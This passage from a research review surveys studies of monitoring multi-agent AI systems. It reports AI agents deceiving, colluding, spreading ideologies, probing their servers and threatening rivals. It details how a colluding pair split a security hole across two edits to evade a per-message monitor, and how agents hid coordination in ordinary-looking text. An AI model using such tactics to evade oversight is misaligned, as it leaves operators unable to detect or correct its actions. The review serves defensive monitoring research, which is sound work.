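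Misalignment may also appear more in agents' actions than in their words. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which made it misaligned, and then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 on the first model's descriptions of itself. The copies became misaligned at slightly higher rates, but the increase was in their actions as agents. They made openly misaligned statements less often than the first model did. A monitor that read only messages would therefore underestimate their misalignment. This transfer required training, so conversation alone would not cause it, but an operator might cause it by training new agents on old conversation logs.

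### Spread from one agent to the next

Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent like a computer virus. Later experiments tested whether agents also pass on a goal by persuading each other.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with a planted ideology among five ordinary agents working on a coding project. Each agent had 30 turns, and the planted agent could only send messages. A model then graded each agent's memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as converted only if its file clearly advocated the ideology. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as protecting whales, spread more widely. Conversions were rare when the planted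 agent could reach only one other agent directly, and a brief warning in the system prompt protected agents almost completely.

The misalignment was obvious from the planted agent's first messages, which ignored the coding project and asked recipients to adopt its principles. A per-message monitor that knew the task could have flagged the first one. In the Gemini groups, converted agents abandoned their work, wrote manifestos into shared files and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials, agents probed the cloud server they were running on.

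Later messages can be much harder to recognise. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and remembered only what they had written into files after each meeting ended. Over a series of up to ten meetings, some ideologies faded, but the habit of passing something on survived. One message about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. A monitor that searched for the original ideology would miss this version. The instruction to pass it on would still be in the agents' files, which a message monitor may not read.

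In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) introduced a bias with no obvious sign of it, even in the first agent's prompt. They used subliminal prompting, in which text biases a model towards a concept that has no apparent connection with the text. Six agents running Qwen2.5-7B formed a chain in which each talked to the next. The researchers told the first agent to favour a three-digit number that makes this model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, which were less than 1 percent of the total.

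On average over ten such numbers, the sixth agent named lions 3.1 times as often as a model that had not taken part in any conversation. Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, and the sixth agent named lions 2.1 times as often as agents did after those conversations.

The evidence that misalignment spreads in this way is weaker. In a chain of three agents, the researchers measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The third agent answered 73.8 percent of the questions correctly after conversations about numbers chosen to make the model less truthful, and 74.2 percent after conversations about numbers chosen to make it more truthful. Without any conversation, the model scored 78.7 percent, so most of the loss came from having a conversation at all. The version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*, replaces "viral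 misalignment" in its subtitle with "spreading subliminal biases", which fits the results better.

If an agent says during a task that it loves a number, a monitor might flag the message as off-topic. But the monitor couldn't tell from any single message how the number affects the agents that receive it. To find out, it would have to question those agents before and after the conversation.

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. In each of five rounds, the agents talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after more than 3,500 games, the researchers gave an agent yes/no questionnaires on 12 traits. The change in its Machiavellianism score, in percentage points,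 differed sharply between models.

| Model | All three agents told only to play competitively | One partner told to be malicious, the other benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 (not significant) | +36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 |

The agent in these figures had the same instructions in both settings. Chang and colleagues suggest that models attend less to their system prompt as a conversation grows, but repeating the prompt at every turn made the problem worse in several models. No agent played without other models in either setting, so part of the change may come from the competitive game itself.

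The questionnaire also doesn't show whether the agent's messages had changed enough for a monitor to notice. Instead of reading messages, a monitor could question a copy of the agent. If the agent's normal score is known, about 50 questions would distinguish a 14-point shift from chance. At one call per question, checking one agent once would already take half as many calls as reading every message in the clinics' conversation.

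Honest agents can spread a falsehood too. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of three agents received false information before a debate. On an ethics task, the group's accuracy after the debate was 7 to 12 percentage points lower than if the agents had simply voted, because the misinformed agent persuaded the others. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate often did better than voting. The persuaded agents are honest, so a monitor that flags every false statement may flag several of them before it finds the source.

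### Conformity

Agents can also change position just because most of the others hold a different one. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B that chose between two opinions, with no rule or reward for agreeing in their prompts. Groups that started evenly split moved towards the opinion the model tends to favour. If the other opinion had a large enough majority at the start, the group settled on that one instead. The effect did not occur with every model or every pair of opinions. The paper calls it "collective misalignment", meaning a departure from the group's own leaning, which may or may not be what the operator wants.

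A monitor can't detect this from one message, because each agent just states an acceptable opinion. It has to count opinions over time, which ordinary code can do with little compute if the agents state them in a fixed format.

The wording of messages may also give a clue. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a persistent minority of biased agents shifted the opinions of neutral ones. With Llama 3.2, the shift was faster and larger than a classical numerical model of opinion change predicts. The neutral agents' justifications came to resemble the minority's even where their stated opinions had moved only moderately. Wording could provide early warning if it changed before opinions did, but the researchers didn't track individual agents round by round, so the order is unknown.

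*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that agents in a debate may adopt each other's answers without the reasoning behind them. When they disagreed about facts, they tended to soften or delete the conflicting steps. The paper uses "misalignment" to mean differences in reasoning, which need not involve bad intent. However, the final messages can look like independent agreement, and a monitor can find a deleted objection only by comparing an agent's final message with its previous one.

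How strongly agents conform depends on when they speak. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), GPT mostly kept its verdicts on moral dilemmas when all models answered at the same time, but conformed when they answered in turn. When GPT spoke first and Claude third, GPT steered the verdict towards finding the person not at fault in more than 70 percent of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The clinics' agents also speak in turn, so the bookkeeper always reads the negotiator's claim before writing its own message.

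However, agents do not always drift. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) assigned opposing positions to two debating agents. Most models almost never departed from their assigned positions over five turns unless the prompts added a relationship between the agents. Five turns is short, but the result is evidence against the idea that conversation alone makes agents abandon their instructions.

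### Collusion

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also measured who gained from the agents' actions, because collusion can look like useful cooperation in the messages. The agents allocated software tasks, scheduled meetings or managed patients and supplies in hospitals. Each of these settings has a formula for the reward of every agent and of the whole group, so ordinary code can calculate what each agent could have achieved.

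An agent's regret is the highest reward it could have obtained, with everyone else's choices unchanged, minus the reward it did obtain. A coalition's advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose two of six agents form a coalition. If they missed out on 1 and 3 points, their average regret is 2. If the other four missed out on 4, 5, 5 and 6 points, their average regret is 5, so the coalition's advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. This calculation doesn't require a model to judge the conversation. A positive advantage doesn't prove collusion, because the two agents may just have chosen well.

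For this reason, Nakamura and colleagues compared matched groups that differed only in whether two randomly chosen agents had a private channel. They did not suggest that the two agents collude, and they ran the same ten starting conditions with and without the channel for each of 19 models. A separate model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. With the private channel, the rating rose by an average of 0.51 (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the increase may be due to chance.

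The paper's main text reports that 57.89 percent of models (11 of 19) gained some advantage without being told to collude, but about half would do so if the channel had no effect. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant gain of 2.18 across 50 starting conditions, but the researchers had picked it for its high score in the first test. They also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. The experiment is decent evidence that private channels change how agents talk, but weak evidence that they make agents collude in practice.

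The signs come early in these environments because the agents talk for several rounds before they act. When the researchers told agents to collude, a single private message could contain the whole plan, including how to steer the others away from good tasks. Without such instructions, a typical private message claimed a task and suggested that the partner choose another to avoid duplication. Operators want agents to divide work this way, so one such message is not enough to identify collusion. Some agents that planned to collude also did not follow through.

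A monitor that can read agents' private messages can be effective against open plotting. In an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini read the private messages of agents instructed to collude, and it posted the suspicious ones where everyone could see them. Across 40 paired runs, the coalition's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. A monitor that checks single actions has less information, and Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *ORBIT* that such checks gave no measurable protection against collusion.

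The regret measure would take little compute to run, but it works only if the operator knows both the reward formula and the members of the coalition. The clinics have no formula for what each agent should gain from an honest purchase. Checking all 15 possible pairs in a group of six agents would produce more false alarms.

### The arrangement of the group

Drawing on earlier work, Hagag and colleagues name three architectural features that make a group of agents more vulnerable: the group divides tasks into parts, shows each agent only some of the information, and spreads responsibility. A harmful task can then reach the agents as harmless-looking pieces, which a monitor would have to put back together.

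Some positions also give an agent much more power. In the hospital environment of Nakamura and colleagues, one agent distributed supplies to all departments. When it joined a coalition instructed to sabotage the system, overall regret rose from 0.04–0.09 in normal operation to 0.16–0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions of department agents usually did less damage. An operator with a limited budget should therefore inspect the supply agent more often. Monitoring only the hospitals' overall performance would not be enough, because a covert coalition that included this agent could benefit while overall regret stayed normal.

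It is less clear how connections between agents affect the spread of errors. Weckbecker and colleagues cite the same earlier study for two opposite claims, that dense networks spread errors less and that sparse ones do. In the meeting environment of Nakamura and colleagues, agents often put little trust in false claims when their network let them check with near neighbours. Giving every agent the true record of a person's availability reduced acceptance of a false claim from eight of 40 cases to none. The equivalent for the clinics would be to show the supplier's email to the bookkeeper and the buyer as well as the negotiator.

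### How often it happens without a plant

Experiments with planted agents and scripted coalitions can measure how well a monitor detects a known problem, but not how common the problem is. That frequency strongly affects the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier example, 14 percent of alarms were real when one conversation in 100 was bad, but fewer than 2 percent would be real if one in 1,000 were bad. Planted behaviour may also look different from behaviour that arises naturally. Anderson suggests that the planted ideologies may have been easy to stop partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate.

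The best evidence without a planted agent comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared agents working alone with agents working in organisations. The organisations, a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company, were less aligned but achieved more of their business goals. In the transcripts, agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. The difference remained after the researchers excluded cases where an agent refused the task, and human raters who didn't know which setup they were judging also found it.

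This kind of failure could begin as soon as a coordinator divides up the work, and there may be no suspicious message. A monitor would need to know the limits on the whole task and read several agents' messages to notice that nobody is applying them.

Other unprompted results are less general. In Chang and colleagues' games, two of the four models became more antisocial without a malicious partner, while the other two changed little or improved on most antisocial traits. The rate of misaligned emails in Li and colleagues' vending simulation may also depend heavily on the models. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a similar business simulation. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which did not receive that training. An operator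 who switches to a new model therefore can't assume that the old model's rate of misaligned behaviour still applies.

Some evidence also comes from outside simulations. OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that these agents probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Peer pressure may therefore have worsened their misbehaviour without starting it.

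## Experiments on what a monitor needs to read

Message 38 in the clinics' conversation looks harmless unless the monitor also reads the supplier's email. A monitor may be able to recognise other kinds of misbehaviour from a single message, which would save the operator the compute needed to read more.

### One response at a time

The simplest monitor receives one task and one response and decides whether the response is acceptable. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models in this role. Its 3,010 test cases form 1,505 pairs, each with a bad and a harmless response to the same task, so a monitor can't do well just by recognising suspicious tasks. Individual models missed from under 10 percent to about 70 percent of the bad responses. Models that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), although a few, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast,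 kept both rates fairly low.

Part of this trade-off may come from each model's threshold for flagging a message rather than its ability to recognise attacks. Gosmar and Dahl could separate the two when they tested their Sentinel Agents, which monitor a shared conversation on behalf of everyone in it, because these monitors returned risk scores. With default thresholds, Gemma 4 12B caught 84 percent of 500 attack messages and flagged 11 percent of 500 harmless ones, while Qwen3 8B caught 43 percent and flagged 2 percent. The researchers then chose new thresholds on half of the messages and tested them on the other half, where Qwen3's detection rate rose from 40 to 69 percent and its false-alarm rate rose only from 1.6 to 4.1 percent. An operator who compares monitors at their default settings may therefore reject one that only needs a different threshold.

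In the tests by Yang and colleagues, detection also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Monitors were best at catching open violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. They missed many more cases of sycophancy, in which a hint in the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer. Their performance was in between when a model exploited a loophole to appear successful. When monitors had to quote evidence for their verdicts, they missed fewer open violations but raised far more false alarms. Quoting evidence hardly helped them catch sycophancy, perhaps because the hint influences the whole response, leaving no single passage to quote.

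Another possible reason is that the monitor had to judge from one response what the researchers had established by comparing two. They kept a sycophancy case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it. An operator could make the same comparison by running the agent again without the hint, but that would roughly double the compute the agent uses for every response checked. In a group, the hint might also be in any of the earlier messages from other agents.

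A monitor can sometimes miss fewer cases by doing more computation on the same text. The version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers missed far fewer cases than the version that answers directly. Training a small monitor is another option, but the benefit was narrow. After training on examples of insecure code, Qwen3-4B missed none of the insecure code in the test, compared with 59 percent before, and its false-alarm rate on that test was only 3 percent. However, it then missed 86 percent of the cases in which a model exploited a loophole in a coding task. Even when trained on all the available data, it missed 70 percent of unfamiliar loophole cases, compared with 49 percent for the original model. A small trained monitor can therefore be a good choice for a known kind of misconduct if the operator has labelled examples of it, but it is a poor general safeguard.

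Some lies, such as the one in message 38, are impossible to recognise from the message alone. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, Gemma, relying only on its own knowledge, caught 68 of 100 messages that contained false or unsupported claims or prompts meant to produce them. Their design also includes a component that checks claims against trusted sources, but the test didn't use it.

This test probably overstates the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic, because many of the harmless messages deliberately quoted attacks or discussed security. At the test's rate of 11 percent per message, a harmless conversation of 100 messages would produce about 11 false alarms.

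### ORBIT's test of a per-message monitor

Hagag and colleagues built ORBIT to compare defences under the same conditions. It extends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. A researcher chooses the agents, their connections, the task, the attack and the defence in a configuration file, and can change one while keeping the others the same. The tasks cover web browsing, desktop computers, customer service, shared resources and code.

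In the most relevant coding experiment, agents running GPT-5.4 fixed several real bugs in one shared codebase, with a separate agent or team working on each bug. In one version, the researchers told a single agent to fix its bug and also insert a security hole, such as code that passes a user's input straight to the operating system. They suggested disguising the hole as something ordinary, such as a system health check.

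In the other version, two agents each inserted half of a security vulnerability. For example, one agent moves the code that opens files into a new function, leaves out the check for forbidden file paths, and adds a comment that the calling code does the check. The other agent calls the function without checking. An outsider can then read forbidden files. The two agents could coordinate only through comments and notes in the code.

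The monitor ran on GPT-5 Nano, a weaker model than the agents used. It judged every message and tool call with no memory of earlier ones and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. ORBIT blocked anything that scored 0.5 or more. A second defence, the guardian, worked the same way but also read the agent's history. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 50 runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

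| Defence | One compromised agent | Colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% (58–83) | 30% (19–44) |
| Per-message monitor | 12% (6–24) | 30% (19–44) |
| Guardian | 12% (6–24) | 34% (22–48) |

The monitor cut the single agent's success rate by 60 percentage points but had no measurable effect on the colluding pair's. With only 50 runs, the interval for the effect on the pair runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14, so the monitor could have prevented almost half of the successful collusion without the experiment showing it. But the difference between the two effects is too large to be chance, with an interval from 40 to 80 points.

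The monitor intervened repeatedly in the runs with one compromised agent but found almost nothing to block in the runs with a colluding pair. Code that passes a user's input to the operating system is suspicious wherever it appears. The colluding pair instead moved code into a function and called that function, which programmers do all the time, and the security hole existed only once both changes were in place. A stricter threshold probably wouldn't solve this, because a monitor that blocked such edits would also block a lot of honest work.

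The monitor's instructions may have contributed to the result. Hagag and colleagues list what the monitor should block in cases of injected instructions and compromised agents, but not in cases of collusion. A monitor instructed to look for missing checks might have flagged the comment that left the check to the calling code.

### False blocks and the threshold

The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 runs without an attack, or 28 percent. The agents usually recovered by trying another approach. They fixed 52 percent of the bugs with the monitor and 55.5 percent without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Hagag and colleagues also tested higher thresholds, which block fewer actions.

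| Threshold | Monitor: attack success | Monitor: false blocks | Guardian: attack success | Guardian: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

The paper's figures show that raising the threshold to 0.9 keeps more than two thirds of the security gain, although the paper concludes that most of the gain is lost. At 0.9, the compromised agent succeeded in 30 percent of runs, 42 points below the 72 percent without a monitor, and there were a ninth as many false blocks as at 0.5. If a human has to review every block, 0.9 may be the better setting. If agents can simply try again, the extra false blocks at 0.5 do little harm.

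However, a compromised agent can also try again, because ORBIT tells agents when it blocks their actions. A determined attacker could use this feedback to find a wording that passes. The attacks in these experiments followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the defence, so the results probably overstate how well the monitor would do against such an attacker. A language model classified whether each attack had succeeded, and its labels matched a human's in 91 of 100 cases. That is accurate enough to detect a 60-point effect but not small differences between defences.

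A per-message monitor of this kind needs access to every tool call before the call runs, and the agents wait for each verdict. In another ORBIT scenario, in which agents divided up software tasks, the monitor's delays used up so much of the time limit that agents running newer models got only about 40 percent of their turns, and the researchers had to exclude those results. Money was less of a problem, since 50 coding runs with four bugs each cost about $41, or 82 cents per run, for the agents and the monitor together.

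### One agent's history

The guardian's extra reading made little or no difference in the other experiments either. When users asked browser agents running Qwen3-235B for harmful actions, the attack succeeded in 36 percent of cases without a defence, 10 percent with the per-message monitor and 9 percent with the guardian. When users asked agents running GPT-4o to write malware, both defences reduced success from 11 percent to zero. In these attacks, a single action was usually enough to reveal the problem.

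The guardian had a different weakness against collusion: it keeps a separate history for each agent. When the second agent calls the unsafe function, the guardian rereads what that agent has written, but not the other agent's edit. Because the guardian is therefore not a conversation-level monitor, its failure doesn't show that a monitor reading both agents together would fail.

In the clinics' conversation, a guardian of this kind would read 157,500 tokens, about ten times as many as the per-message monitor. With the same number of tokens and a fifth of the calls, a monitor could read the whole group's history once per round and compare what different agents wrote. This seems a better use of the tokens unless the operator has to block individual actions.

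An agent's history should matter more when misbehaviour builds up slowly. Gosmar and Dahl tested this with the check for suspicious patterns mentioned earlier, which looks at the sequence of messages but not their content. It caught every conversation with repeated probing, bursts of messages or gradual escalation. But it missed all ten attacks in which the sender changed and flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question.

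Simple text-matching rules, which check content but not history, caught the attacks with escalation or a change of sender but none of those with probing or bursts. Together, the two methods caught all 50 attacks but still flagged the same 25 harmless conversations. A language model given both the history and the content might distinguish a legitimate repeated question from probing, but the researchers didn't run one on these conversations. They recommend treating the pattern check as a hint for a language model or the coordinating agent rather than a verdict.

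### Several agents together

The main argument for Sentinel Agents is that each agent receives only part of the conversation, so it can't detect a plan that involves several others. In the design, a monitor can run beside a single agent as a "sidecar" and check that agent's incoming and outgoing messages. This is fast, but the operator needs one monitor per agent, and none reads the whole conversation. A listener that receives all traffic can combine text rules, pattern checks, fact-checking and a language model.

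Gosmar and Dahl's prototype was such a listener, built for three agents that plan a trip, but the 1,000 messages in the main test came from 946 conversations, so nearly all were the only message from their conversation. The researchers didn't test collusion. Their results help in choosing a per-message monitor, but they aren't yet evidence that a listener can recognise coordinated misconduct.

To recognise the split security hole in ORBIT, a monitor would need to see only the two edits side by side, which a review of the combined code before release would provide. The difficulty is knowing which pieces to read together.

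Ordinary code can help with this by recording who wrote to whom, who changed each file and who used it afterwards. A language model would then read only the connected pieces. If the two edits and the surrounding code came to 2,000 tokens, the model would read less than a seventh as many tokens as the 15,000 in the clinics' conversation. The operator needs the file records as well as the messages. ORBIT's colluding agents coordinated through notes in the code, so a record of direct messages would not have shown their contact.

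Another approach is to control what the agents themselves read. In one of ORBIT's defences, a second model without tools summarises every tool output before the agent receives it. The colluding pair succeeded in 24 percent of runs with this defence and 30 percent without it, a difference that may be due to chance. In the transcripts, the summaries appear to have left out some of the notes the colluding agents had written for each other. They also left out information that honest agents needed, and the share of bugs fixed fell by 9 percentage points even when there was no attack. For an operator worried mainly about collusion, that is a large drop in bug fixing for an uncertain benefit.

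### Many conversations at once

Some misconduct leaves no clear sign even in a complete conversation. Suppose the clinics' negotiator secretly favours one of four equally good suppliers. Each purchase has a reasonable explanation, so a monitor that reads one conversation would find nothing wrong. In 40 purchases, an honest negotiator would choose each supplier about ten times. If the negotiator chose one supplier 20 times, the operator should be suspicious, because an honest negotiator would choose that supplier at least 20 times in fewer than one in 1,000 such series.

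Ordinary code can do this count from 40 short purchase records, while a language model would have to read 600,000 tokens to cover the 40 conversations in full. But the code can find only patterns that someone thought to count. If it checks 100 independent patterns, the probability that at least one looks this unusual by chance rises to about 6 percent. A language model might detect a pattern nobody had specified, but it could also mistake coincidences for real patterns, and it would probably have to work from summaries.

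The operator also has to keep records from many conversations in one place, which may be difficult if the conversations concern different customers. Detection is slow because the evidence builds up over dozens of purchases. Reading across conversations is therefore better suited to finding a persistent bias than to stopping a particular order.

### Internal activations

Even a monitor that reads every message can miss coordination that agents hide in ordinary-looking text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses the agents' internal activations instead. Each agent had its own probe, a small classifier that turns a model's activations into a score for some property, such as deception. The monitor combined these scores to judge the group.

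The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested them on different tasks without further training. In one of these tasks, colluding agents counted cards at blackjack and shared the information in public through hidden signals. On each of four open-weight models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts and had examples from the committee discussions, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. Language models could reliably tell colluding runs from harmless ones only after receiving examples of this type of hidden signal.

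This is strong evidence that activations can contain information that a monitor doesn't get from the text. It is weaker evidence that an operator could rely on a monitor that uses activations today, because the best way of combining the scores differed between tasks, and an operator would have to choose one without knowing which would work best.

The choice is difficult because the monitor doesn't know who might be colluding. Let p₀(X) be the probability of the probe scores X if nobody colludes, and p_G(X) their probability if the agents in group G collude. The monitor can look for the single most suspicious group, using

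max over G of p_G(X) / p₀(X)

or it can take a weighted average of the same ratio over all groups. With n agents, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more. That makes 26 groups for the clinics' five agents, which a computer can check in an instant, but over a million for 20 agents. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best in every case and think it likely that none exists, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is.

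An operator also can't determine from an AUROC where to set the threshold. According to Rose and colleagues, a later study by Das and colleagues found that when the colluding agents knew about the monitoring, the probes still ranked most runs correctly, but the detection rate at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. An operator who set the threshold on earlier traffic might therefore miss many cases without noticing.

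Another problem is that the agents in the training data colluded because someone had told them to, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise such instructions. The probes worked only partly on agents that colluded without instructions in environments built by other teams. Monitors that read text would struggle with some of these cases too. In one environment, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

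Rose and colleagues also describe a way to combine probe readings over a conversation without knowing what collusion looks like. For each reading, the monitor computes p, the probability of a score at least this high if the agents are harmless. It then converts each p into a factor, for example 0.5/√p, and multiplies the factors. If the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, the chance that a harmless conversation triggers an alarm is at most 1 percent, however long it lasts.

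A reading with p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5, so three such readings at the start raise the product to 125 and trigger an alarm. A typical harmless reading, with p = 0.5, gives a factor of 0.71. After seven of those, the monitor would need five suspicious readings instead of three. This method shares the weakness of Wald's test that a long harmless record counts in the agent's favour. The guarantee depends on accurate values of p, so it fails if the scores of harmless agents shift after the operator measures them.

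Probes use little compute if the operator already runs the models, because the models calculate the activations anyway. The operator must control every agent's model, have labelled examples of collusion and, most likely, retrain the probes whenever a model changes. If the clinics ran the negotiator's model themselves, a probe for deception might flag message 38 without access to the supplier's email. But it would not show which statement was false, so a reviewer would still have to find the email.

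## Experiments on early warning and on finding the responsible agent

A reviewer who reads the clinics' conversation after message 100 has 13 misleading messages, an expensive order and a supplier's email that contains no withdrawal. A monitor that runs during the conversation has only the prefix, meaning the messages so far. At message 38, the prefix contains a single unconfirmed claim. Even checking the email wouldn't prove the claim false, because the supplier might have withdrawn by telephone, and the clinics haven't lost any money yet.

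The monitor also has more chances to raise a false alarm, because it makes a decision repeatedly while the reviewer makes only one. Waiting makes the decision easier but leaves less time to correct the record.

### An alarm from the agent's own uncertainty

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tried to predict failures. They call an agent rogue if it makes the whole group fail, for example by passing on invented information. They suspected that such an agent is often confused beforehand, and that the confusion shows in the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

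Their monitor looks at the places where the agent's choice matters, both in its written reasoning and in its final action. In a detective game, these are the places where the agent names a suspect. The main signal is entropy,

−Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each option. If an agent gives one suspect 90 percent and another 10 percent, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives ten suspects 10 percent each, the entropy is 2.30. The monitor also calculates varentropy, which measures how much −ln p varies between options, and kurtosis, which measures how strongly a few extreme values dominate. It keeps the highest value of each measure in the turn and can also use the turn number.

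To train the monitor, Barbi and colleagues let the agents play and labelled every turn by whether the game ended in success. They fitted a simple classifier that estimates the probability of success from numerical signals. They used separate games to choose the best signals and the best probability threshold, below which the monitor intervenes.

These labels are crude. In the clinics' case, they would mark all 37 messages before the lie as signs of failure, although nothing was wrong with them. The method also needs examples of both outcomes. Barbi and colleagues could not use two weaker models in one of their environments because the agents almost never succeeded. An operator looking for rare misconduct would have plenty of successes but few failures to learn from.

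The intervention is a reset. In the detective game, the agents start again from the beginning, at most once or twice. If they have already done something irreversible, they only repeat the last round's discussion, without knowing they had it before.

### Three tests of the monitor

Barbi and colleagues built an environment called WhoDunitEnv for the detective game. In one version, only the first agent knows what the culprit looks like, and only the second has descriptions of the ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone or 31 turns have passed. With one reset, the monitor raised the share of games won by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. In another version, where all agents know the suspects and each holds a few facts about the culprit, the gains were 4.1 to 7.0 points. The largest gain, 17.4 points,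 came from the first version with Llama, 14 suspects and two resets.

A reset gives the agents another chance to win, so even a monitor that triggers resets at useless moments might help. The results for Qwen in the first version show how much the timing mattered.

| Monitor and intervention | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Worst monitor in validation | 62.0% | 30.6 |
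| Best monitor, one reset | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Best monitor, two resets | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Redoing only the step of the agent that triggered the alarm | 56.6% | 20.1 |

The worst monitor used almost as many turns as the best monitor with one reset, but its win rate was 8 points lower. Most of the gain therefore came from resetting at the right time. The second reset added only 2 points and took about 11 more turns.

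The second test used GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishery. In each round they decide how much to catch and then discuss their plans, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the original stock. The group succeeds if the stock lasts for 12 rounds. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the monitor raised the success rate from 35 to 55 percent, which is the 20-point gain in the paper's abstract. This gain could be due to chance, because there were only 20 test games and each rate has a margin of error of about 20 points. GPT-4o always succeeded with or without the monitor, but used the fish somewhat more efficiently with it. In the third test, on writing code, Barbi and colleagues report a gain of at most 2.5 percent.

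The monitor itself needs very little compute, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. The operator needs access to the probabilities of at least the ten most likely tokens. Most of the overhead comes from repeated work, which made the detective games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on average.

The experiment shows that alarms came early enough to help in some games, but its success rates and game lengths don't show how many turns passed between the first mistake and the alarm. It therefore gives no detection delay to compare with the 2.8 bad messages that CUSUM needed in theory. The attribution studies below can't provide this delay either, because they start from runs that have already failed.

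### Confusion is different from intent

Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases in which the monitor had triggered in games with Llama. In 24 of them, an agent had shared false information. In eight, an agent kept asking about the same suspect. In four, an agent had lost track of its role, and in two, an agent had forgotten something it had learned earlier. The researchers found no concrete problem in the other 12.

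All of these are errors rather than misalignment. The detectives shared a goal and had no reason to deceive each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate lies. A negotiator that has decided to lie may be quite certain which supplier to name, in which case its entropy would be low. A reset might help if the negotiator had misread the email, but it would do little to stop a liar, which could tell the same lie again.

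The monitor could still notice a lie indirectly. When the negotiator's claim contradicts an offer from an earlier round, the bookkeeper may become unsure which price to use, and that uncertainty could trigger an alarm on the bookkeeper's message. An operator who assumes that the agent that triggered the alarm is at fault may then blame the agent that was misled. In the detective game, redoing only the step of the agent that triggered the alarm gave slightly worse results than doing nothing, probably because the misleading messages were still in the conversation.

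### From an alarm to a culprit

To repair the conversation, the clinics need both detection, which means finding that something is wrong, and attribution, which means identifying the agent and, if possible, the step that caused the failure. Suppose they return to the end of round 7, the last point before the lie. If the alarm comes at message 43, they discard eight messages. If it comes at message 73, they discard 38, and if it comes after message 75, they also have to cancel an order.

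But they can do this only if they know that the trouble began in round 8. If they repeat only the current round after an alarm at message 43, message 38 stays in the record and the other agents still treat the supplier as having withdrawn.

Naming the wrong agent can be worse than naming nobody. The bookkeeper is easy to suspect because its budget is visibly wrong. If the clinics replace it, the new bookkeeper reads the same false claim and produces the same budget, and the buyer still places the expensive order in round 15. The clinics will have paid for an investigation and replaced an agent that was working properly, and they will probably have stopped looking for the one responsible.

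### Why the exact step is hard to find

Researchers often test attribution methods on Who&When, a collection of records from failed multi-agent runs. An algorithm assembled some of the agent groups, and people designed the others. The failures occurred naturally. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each record, and a method has to find both.

Finding the decisive step is much harder than finding the responsible agent. In the clinics' conversation, a random guess would name the right agent one time in five but the right message one time in 100. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the study that introduced Who&When, the best method named the right agent in about 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in about 14.2 percent.

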